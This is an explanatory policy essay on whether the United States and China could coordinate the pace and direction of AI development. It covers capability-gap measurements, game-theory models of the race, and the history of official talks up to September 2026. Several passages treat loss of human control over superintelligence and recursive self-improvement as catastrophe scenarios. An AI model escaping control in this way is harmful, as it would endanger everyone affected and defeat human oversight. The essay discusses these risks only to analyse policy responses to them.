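# Coordinating technological progress between the United States and China: what cooperation would require

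## What there is to coordinate: the pace and the direction of technology

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments have declared that they intend to lead. To coordinate, they would have to agree on how fast to go and what to build, even though each wants to lead. Governments have faced versions of this problem before, over nuclear weapons, cyber operations, energy research and scientific exchange. AI is the main case today because most current proposals concern it.

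The United States and China could coordinate the pace of a technology, meaning how fast its capabilities advance, and its direction, meaning which uses and which protective technologies receive effort first. An agreement on pace might oblige both governments, for one year, to stop any company on their territory from training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute. (Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips.) An agreement on direction might commit both to build a shared system for forecasting the spread of infectious disease across borders. Sun (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes such a system as one of several joint projects in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*.

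The two governments could agree on direction without agreeing on pace, or the reverse. They could run the disease forecasts together while their companies raced at full speed on everything else. They could also cap training runs while each used its whole allowance for weapons. Castro (2025) recalls in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that American and Soviet scientists worked together on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material during the Cold War, while their governments remained rivals. More recently, in November 2026, President Trump announced that Washington would accept nothing that would "control or stifle" AI, which is a refusal on pace. VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, reported that he and President Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, which is an understanding on direction.

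Pace and direction are linked in one case, because AI research is itself a use of AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. A company that assigns its models to that work is making a choice about direction that also changes the pace of later AI progress.

Besides restraint, many proposals for coordination aim for what their supporters call "pro-social" or broadly beneficial development. The phrase is loose, but it is most useful if it means that the gains reach people widely, inside and outside the two countries, and that the harms stay in check. Sun worries that automation will raise productivity but cause structural unemployment, so that AI widens disparities instead of improving livelihoods. Castro, who works at an American technology-policy institute, separates harms that stay within one country from those that cross borders.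 A self-driving car that fails in Shenzhen is China's problem, whereas a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone. Spreading gains and limiting harms can require different paces. Faster progress may bring medicines sooner but leave less time to build safeguards, so a government can favour broad benefit and still be undecided about speed.

### What each government says it wants from AI

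The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in the summer of 2025. Its introduction describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and promises that winning will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The plan calls for faster innovation at home, for more data centres, electricity and chip factories, and for diplomacy. The diplomatic measures are to export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and enforce export controls more strictly. Export controls are legal limits on selling or renting technology to foreign buyers, and in this field they apply mainly to advanced AI chips.

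The plan puts speed first, but it also addresses the direction of technology. It lists research into interpretability (how a model arrives at its output) and control, investment in biosecurity, a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

Trump restated the priority to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to A News, in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" but added that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management. In the fuller text in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, he credits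 AI, which he calls "superintelligence", with prosperity "for people all around the globe". He was objecting to international regulation, and it is unclear from his wording whether that would include a deal between two countries. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, not including China, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and securing supply chains for AI.

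China's government also wants to lead. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes Xi's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. AI Plus, which Beijing issued shortly after the American plan, treats AI both as a field in which countries now compete and as a "powerful engine" of growth. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, takes a similar view. Castro notes that Beijing treats AI as central to its "new quality productive forces", its phrase for growth from advanced technology. Werbach, who teaches law and business ethics at the Wharton School, concludes that for China, AI is a means rather than an end. He adds that China has been quicker than the United States to adopt laws on AI, including requirements for public chatbots.

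Beijing favours the kind of international body that Trump rejects. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi argued at the 2025 APEC meeting that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

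Both presidents therefore promise wide benefits, but they differ over how to spread them. Werbach cites a White House adviser whose goal is for American models on American hardware to produce as much of the world's AI output as possible. Xi would spread the benefits through an organisation based in China. Either approach would extend the influence of the country that offers it.

Werbach also finds that the two governments picture the race differently. The Trump administration treats it as one that somebody wins. China's leaders, like the Biden administration before 2025, seem to picture a race that a country can lead but that has no visible end. If the race has a finish line, every month of delay may be decisive, whereas a government in an open-ended race can more easily work on shared dangers while protecting its advantage. Werbach, writing in November 2025, inferred these beliefs from official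 language, which is weak evidence of what either leadership would do under pressure.

### How far apart the two countries are

Official plans are also poor evidence of capability. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for Chinese achievements. Direct measurement is better. Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model that performed equally well.

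The longest record comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure for a newer model. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI scored the results with a method taken from school examinations. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which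 turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and puts them on a scale where each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

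According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models only two months older. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

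Public scoreboards can make the gap look much smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure compares the best DeepSeek and Anthropic scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench (81.1 and 83.4), and a difference in scores does not translate into months. Later that month the rating firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the score. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leading model and the strongest open-weight model, which was Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12. For models whose weights were already public, the gap was 26 points. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests deserve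 more trust, and their results fit a lag of six to eight months better than near-parity.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the summer of 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like American models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities, and it does not predict that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind,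 again for cyber alone. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* seems to repeat that number as a gap in overall intelligence. The article also projects that the overall gap could reach nine months as Washington restricts the renting of chips in Asia and American companies make their models harder to copy.

The word "open" also causes confusion. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That does not compare China with the United States, since OpenAI has released open weights and Alibaba has kept its Qwen3-Max closed. None of these estimates covers models that companies hold back for internal use, or how well an army or an economy uses AI.

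The size of the American lead matters to the debate on pace because some Americans treat it as a limit on how much they can slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in a passage Qian quotes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. On this reasoning, an eight-month lead allows twice the slowdown of a four-month lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer.

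China depends on the United States for advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200, and Qian regards the supply of chips and memory as the tightest limit on Chinese computing power. American electronics and weapons makers, in turn, need minerals from China, which refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium. Each country's efforts to reduce its dependence can feed a security dilemma, in which one state's steps for its own safety make a rival less safe and provoke a response.

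### Forms of cooperation, from the least demanding to the most

Forms of cooperation differ in how much a government has to reveal, how much freedom it gives up and how much it must rely on the other side's word. Talks require the least, because officials can attend them without conceding anything. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a US-China AI dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, requires even less, because the experts who take part do not speak for their governments. Sun proposes using it to explore ideas too sensitive for official meetings, such as which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

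Warning a rival is riskier, because a government that reports a serious AI incident admits a failure, perhaps before it understands the cause, and may expose a weakness. The two governments also agreed in September 2026 on an incident channel, a direct line for such warnings. The channel is a confidence-building measure, a limited step, such as a notification or a visit, that lowers the risk of governments misreading each other without limiting arms or technology.

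With shared rules of use, each side begins to give up options. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Such a rule restricts how the two countries use technology, but not what they develop. It also raises the problem of verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping the agreement. Sun expects little mutual transparency on nuclear systems in the near term, so for now such a rule depends largely on each side's interest in following it.

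Shared research requires the two sides to exchange data, test methods or access to models. Castro would place it lower in the order. He proposes that researchers from both countries track incidents together and probe advanced models for ways to misuse them, which he says requires technical competence but not trust or common rules. His argument is persuasive for published methods and records of past failures. It is less so for joint work on an unreleased frontier model, because everyone taking part in a test that uncovers a new method of cyberattack also learns the method. Werbach points out that neither government is likely to give up its own ability to use AI for cyberattacks.

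Limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. They might cap the compute in a training run, delay a class of models or restrict recursive self-improvement. Each would require a government to forgo capability, impose the limit on its own companies and accept some inspection of their work. The measured lag between the two countries is well under a year, so a few months of undetected cheating could change which one leads. These limits therefore depend on verification more than any other form of cooperation does.

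## When rivals gain from holding back: the incentives

A government is more likely to respect a limit on its own AI development if it expects to lose by breaking it. Analysts usually work out such expectations with game theory. They list each side's choices, put a value on every outcome, and work out which choice serves each side best given what the other may do. For AI, the result depends mainly on how much danger each government thinks it adds by rushing.

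### The race as a two-player game

In this example with invented numbers, two countries each develop advanced AI either carefully or fast. If both are careful, they share in the success and each gains 6. A country that wins alone gains 10, and the loser gains 2. In a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over a powerful AI system, each loses 30. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both countries are careful, q if one is fast, and r if both are fast. If both are fast and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning and so gains 6 on average.

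A country's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A fast country facing a careful rival expects 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q. The careful rival expects 2 − 32q. If both are fast, each expects 6 − 36r.

| Expected payoff to one country | q = 5%, r = 10% | q = 15%, r = 20% | q = 20%, r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
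| Fast, rival careful | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Careful, rival fast | 0.4 | −2.8 | −4.4 |
| Fast, rival fast | 2.4 | −1.2 | −4.8 |

When q is 5% and r is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 2.4 instead of 0.4 against a fast one. Both countries therefore race and get 2.4 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, but who both do worse if they both betray than if they both stay silent.

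When q is 15% and r is 20%, each country prefers care if its rival is careful (6 against 4) and speed if its rival is fast (−1.2 against −2.8). This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Once both countries are careful, neither gains by speeding up, so the main obstacle is doubt about what the other is doing. When q is 20% and r is 30%, each country prefers care whatever its rival does, so it would slow down even without an agreement.

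Against a careful rival, racing stops being worthwhile when its expected payoff, 10 − 40q, falls to 6. This happens when q, the risk of catastrophe, reaches 4/40, or 10%. The 4 is what a country gains by winning alone instead of sharing, and the 40 is the difference between winning (10) and catastrophe (−30). A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives the same kind of threshold. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, both measured against a mutual pause, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

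A country facing a fast rival cannot undo the danger that the rival creates, so it weighs only the danger that its own haste would add. In the example, being careful against a fast rival is worthwhile only if r exceeds q by more than (1 − q)/9, or roughly nine percentage points for the risks used here. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one fast country already brings the full risk and that a second adds nothing. In their one-round game, racing is then always the best response to a rival that races, and cooperation is stable only as a stag hunt. The familiar argument that "they will build it anyway" therefore depends on the factual claim that a second racer adds little danger, which its supporters seldom defend.

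The example also assumes that care removes all risk. If two careful countries still faced a 5% chance of catastrophe, q would have to exceed 14.5% for care to be worthwhile. A government has little reason to slow down if it expects the same outcome at any speed, whether that outcome is disaster or safety.

The two governments do not have to hold the same beliefs for a race to start, because one complacent government is enough. Suppose Washington puts q at 5% and r at 10%, while Beijing puts them at 15% and 20%. Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing then races too, though it would have preferred that both take care.

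In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, must be before a state would pause its development. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. In their model of two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, a state would join a rival's pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. It would pause even while its rival raced if losing control were at least 8.9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less certain to succeed.

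The results for unequal rivals are less encouraging. A clear frontrunner may benefit from pausing because it will probably win anyway, but the country behind sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. The United States is ahead on the measures described earlier, so American restraint might not lead China to hold back too. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but the 15% is the authors' own reading of expert surveys.

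### When the game repeats

Governments make these choices repeatedly, and a country that cheats this year can expect a response next year. This repetition can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first column of the table, if each country stays careful until it catches the other racing and then races for good, a country that cheats collects 8 per round until its rival notices and 2.4 per round afterward. An honest country collects 6 per round throughout.

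Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one, and let k be the number of rounds before the rival notices the cheating. Cooperation holds if d^k ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 2.4), which is about 0.36. So d must be at least 0.36 if the rival notices after one round, 0.77 if it takes four rounds, and about 0.92 if it takes twelve. Cooperation therefore requires more patience when detection is slow, which is one reason the means of checking matter so much to any deal.

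The value of d depends on both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a round lasts a month, most governments are patient enough to reach these values, because few would discount next month by 8%. But even a perfectly patient government whose rival needs a year to notice cheating would cheat if it thought the contest had more than about an 8% chance of ending in any given month. A decisive win or a catastrophe would end the contest and leave nobody in a position to punish the cheat, so a government that expects to win before its rival notices need not fear retaliation.

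Abraham and colleagues build this ending into a second model, in which the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. It has a fixed probability of arriving each round, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from their existing AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these returns matter most, and cooperation is stable as long as the countries earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both rush. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the size of the prize and the fear of catastrophe matter most instead. If both sides knew which round would be the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in it, so they would have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

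Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate from round to round, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These risks counteract the incentive to race for the finish, but only for governments that notice them building up. Role-playing exercises are less encouraging. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players who portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically often ended up negotiating late in the race, and under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both. Such games show how informed people reason in a role, which is weaker evidence than the conduct of real governments. Still, both the games and the algebra suggest that a deal is easier to make while both sides think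 the finish is some way off.

### What makes a race more dangerous

In the worked example a country is either careful or fast, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose any degree of caution. The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first, so caution slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

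The higher µ is, the more skill decides the race and the harder it is for a team to win by cutting corners. The following risks of disaster come from setting µ = 2 in their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

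Lower enmity reduces the danger because losing hurts less. Additional teams usually increase it, although they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about their standing are the most cautious, because they can't tell whether cutting a corner would make the difference. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead takes little care, since it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity.

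Washington and Beijing are close to the model's public case, in which each side knows the other's capability, because published tests give both a rough idea of the gap between them. In the model, information about capability is dangerous, but an agreement needs information about conduct, such as whether a laboratory has kept to a promised limit. The model's result therefore does not mean that the two governments should tell each other less. The difficulty in designing an agreement is to reveal conduct without revealing much about capability.

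Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory, which explains much of the pessimism in their results. Few governments would accept an even chance of victory or the destruction of their own country, even against an enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption, as the worked example does, and stable restraint then becomes possible when the stakes are high enough. The model also leaves out treaties, penalties and second chances.

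### The security dilemma and relative gains

In the games so far, each country knows the other's aims. Real governments have to guess, and Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how this uncertainty can lead even two purely defensive states into an arms race. He thought the severity of the problem depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. The problem is worst when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. A state can protect itself without alarming others when defence is easier and looks different from offence.

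AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both enter a crisis expecting to prevail. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Some fear that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack.

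Rivals may also care about who gains more from a deal. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values an agreement at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. In the worked example, a country that races alone and avoids catastrophe finishes 8 points ahead of its rival. If k is 1, the country values that lead in itself, and the risk at which a country begins to gain from being careful rises from 10% to 25%. With q at 15%, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma instead of the stag hunt it would be if countries counted only their own gains.

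In a 1991 reply, Duncan Snidal argued that concern for relative gains weakens cooperation most when there are only two states. He thought it mattered much less when there are many, because a state that refuses a profitable deal with one partner then falls behind all the others. Robert Powell, also replying in 1991, argued that states worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use it against them in war, and that cooperation becomes feasible again when the losses from fighting would be too great for war to be a serious option.

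Snidal's reply offers limited reassurance here, because only two countries are near the front in AI. Powell's is more useful. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China enormously destructive, so neither country should fear a moderate gain by the other from a joint project. That argument would fail if a lead in AI allowed one side to neutralise the other's nuclear deterrent.

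### The case for racing, and the replies

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case that advocates make for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, holding back means leaving the future to the least scrupulous competitor. Many Americans also see a moral reason to race, because they expect a democracy to use such power less harmfully than an authoritarian state would.

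Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued for a lead on safety grounds in a widely read series of essays in 2024. He wrote that a country comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, while one level with its rival cannot. The equation from Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since in the public case a longer lead produces more caution. But it takes the lead as given. A country that races to create one may cause its rival to speed up too, leaving the gap unchanged and both countries with less time.

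Rendall and colleagues question the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan. He assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, and that Washington could then impose a safety regime or disarm the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly could also give a would-be dictator in the United States the same tools that Aschenbrenner fears in Beijing's hands.

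Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring dominance but argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that expects to be left defenceless has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete. The racing state could avoid that danger only if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, if it could hide a vast project, or if its rivals thought they could win, in which case its own victory would be far from assured. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt.

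Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the attack would happen. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would become serious if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The risk of war would therefore be greatest near the end of a race, when the prospect of future dealings also gives the rivals much less reason to hold back.

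*Against racing to AGI* uses payoffs to describe the disagreement over racing. Only the order of the numbers matters. Advocates of racing implicitly assign 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint against a racer. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower mutual racing from 2 to 1. They count five separate routes to catastrophe, including preventive war and the deliberate misuse of an obedient system, and point out that teaching AI to follow its designers' intentions closes only one. Racing also undermines the safety research its advocates rely on, because discovering that a model is dangerous is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping.

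They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country can build, which software does not quickly increase. A rival can also steal a model. AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels in a common security scheme, and only the top level can stop the best-resourced states. A large and lasting lead is harder to get than a small one, and a small one may be worth little in war.

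Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. In their revised table, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races (1 against 0), so racing never leaves it worse off than holding back. Their case therefore depends mainly on a different claim, that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that agreements or threats can lower the odds further. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

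Their claim about influence is plausible and gives a reason not to treat the other side's choice as fixed, but it is hard to test. They note that top models are often open to download and that researchers still move between countries, which would be unexpected in a full race. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work both papers cite, found no public evidence in China's rhetoric or investment of a national sprint to AGI, and traces the story of such a sprint almost entirely to American sources. But a secret project would leave less public evidence. The critics of racing are also a fairly small group, and Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, so the agreement among those papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

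Other writers doubt that slowing down is the right aim. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, discusses whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, slowing down would prolong the danger. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could increase stability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever course the race takes, through resilience and defences against AI-enabled attack, rather than try to win it or restrict its pace. A government could adopt much of that advice alongside an agreement, and doing so would reduce the harm if the other side cheated.

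### What officials and experts believe about the risk

If beliefs about risk determine which game the two countries are playing, evidence about those beliefs matters more than the choice of model. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects the views of company heads. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that the risk is above zero.

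In the example, 10% is exactly the risk at which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. But that threshold applies only to the risk that haste adds, and the survey respondents were estimating the total risk from AI. Someone who expects a 10% risk at any speed has no reason in this game to hold back. The surveys do not separate the added risk from the total, so the most important quantity in the argument is unmeasured.

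Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are starting to take the danger more seriously, and cite the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. American policy since then fits that trend poorly. Early in 2025, Rendall and colleagues report, the Trump administration targeted most federal employees working on AI for dismissal as part of a cost-cutting drive. In September 2026 Trump was still declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A player who sees a large prize and a small q would talk this way. But his administration has not acted consistently on that view, since it has also loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

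Officials can change their minds quickly. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that both governments were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and that American officials were therefore exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw a winner-take-all race. Four months later the two governments agreed on the US-China AI dialogue. Seeing what Mythos could do seems to have influenced officials more than years of expert warnings, although the danger it demonstrated was cyberattacks, which are more familiar than loss of control.

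Evidence about Chinese beliefs is thinner and comes largely from Americans. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, told the newspaper that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans of AGI's importance, so runaway AI seemed somewhat abstract to them. He also said they tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the same institute as Mehta, thinks Beijing sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through its economy. If he is right, China has less to gain from a sprint, and its advantage from winning, which Roussel and colleagues call W, is small.

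Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden, does not believe China's position is a choice. He told the newspaper that leading Chinese laboratories lack computing power and that some of their leaders doubt they will ever catch up. If he is right, Beijing's restraint could end when its chip supply improves, and an agreement that relied on Chinese indifference to AGI would end with it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi referred to the loss of control over AI, but expresses uncertainty about what to make of it. The speech shows that the top of the Chinese government is aware of the danger, but not how large Xi thinks it is.

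## Official talks: who meets, what has been agreed and where talks have failed

American and Chinese officials have met on and off since 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI. Talks are the most direct way for each government to learn how seriously the other takes those dangers. By early December 2026, the two governments had made some promises about military use of AI and a plan to keep talking, but they had not agreed to any limit on how either country develops AI.

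### The first attempt, in 2023 and 2024

The first high-level talks on AI took place in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed a direct line for AI emergencies. The leaders authorised further talks between officials, who met in Geneva in May 2024.

A large American delegation went to Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. This is largely an American account, and the Chinese participants may remember the meeting differently.

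The talks may have failed because Chinese officials doubted the risk of runaway AI and feared a trap, as Sullivan described. The agenda may also have given them little reason to engage, since the Americans wanted to discuss a danger and the Chinese wanted access to chips. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. Evidence could change the minds of officials who did not believe in the danger, but if they objected to the agenda, the talks would have to include something China wants.

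In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". The pledge was much easier to make than anything the Americans had hoped for in Geneva, because neither country seems to have wanted to give a machine that control and neither had to reveal anything about its systems. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The official talks then lapsed for about a year and a half.

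### The revival in 2026

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived discussion of official AI talks shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. A senior American official told reporters before the visit that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those the two countries have in other fields, but that its form was undecided. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

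Observers disagreed about how much this meant. Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped make talks on AI more pragmatic. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship.

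Reuters first reported the plan for AI talks on 21 July. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda in September. It also reported that state media and commentators in China were suspicious, claiming that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Some Americans were wary too. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington came to believe that earlier trade and cybersecurity agreements with Beijing had put American companies at a disadvantage.

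The two governments held their first AI dialogue since Geneva on Sunday 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks with the United States, met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Two senior trade officials, Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, also took part. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the American side proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats. Bessent announced afterward that the two sides would set up a "US-China AI dialogue" and meet again.

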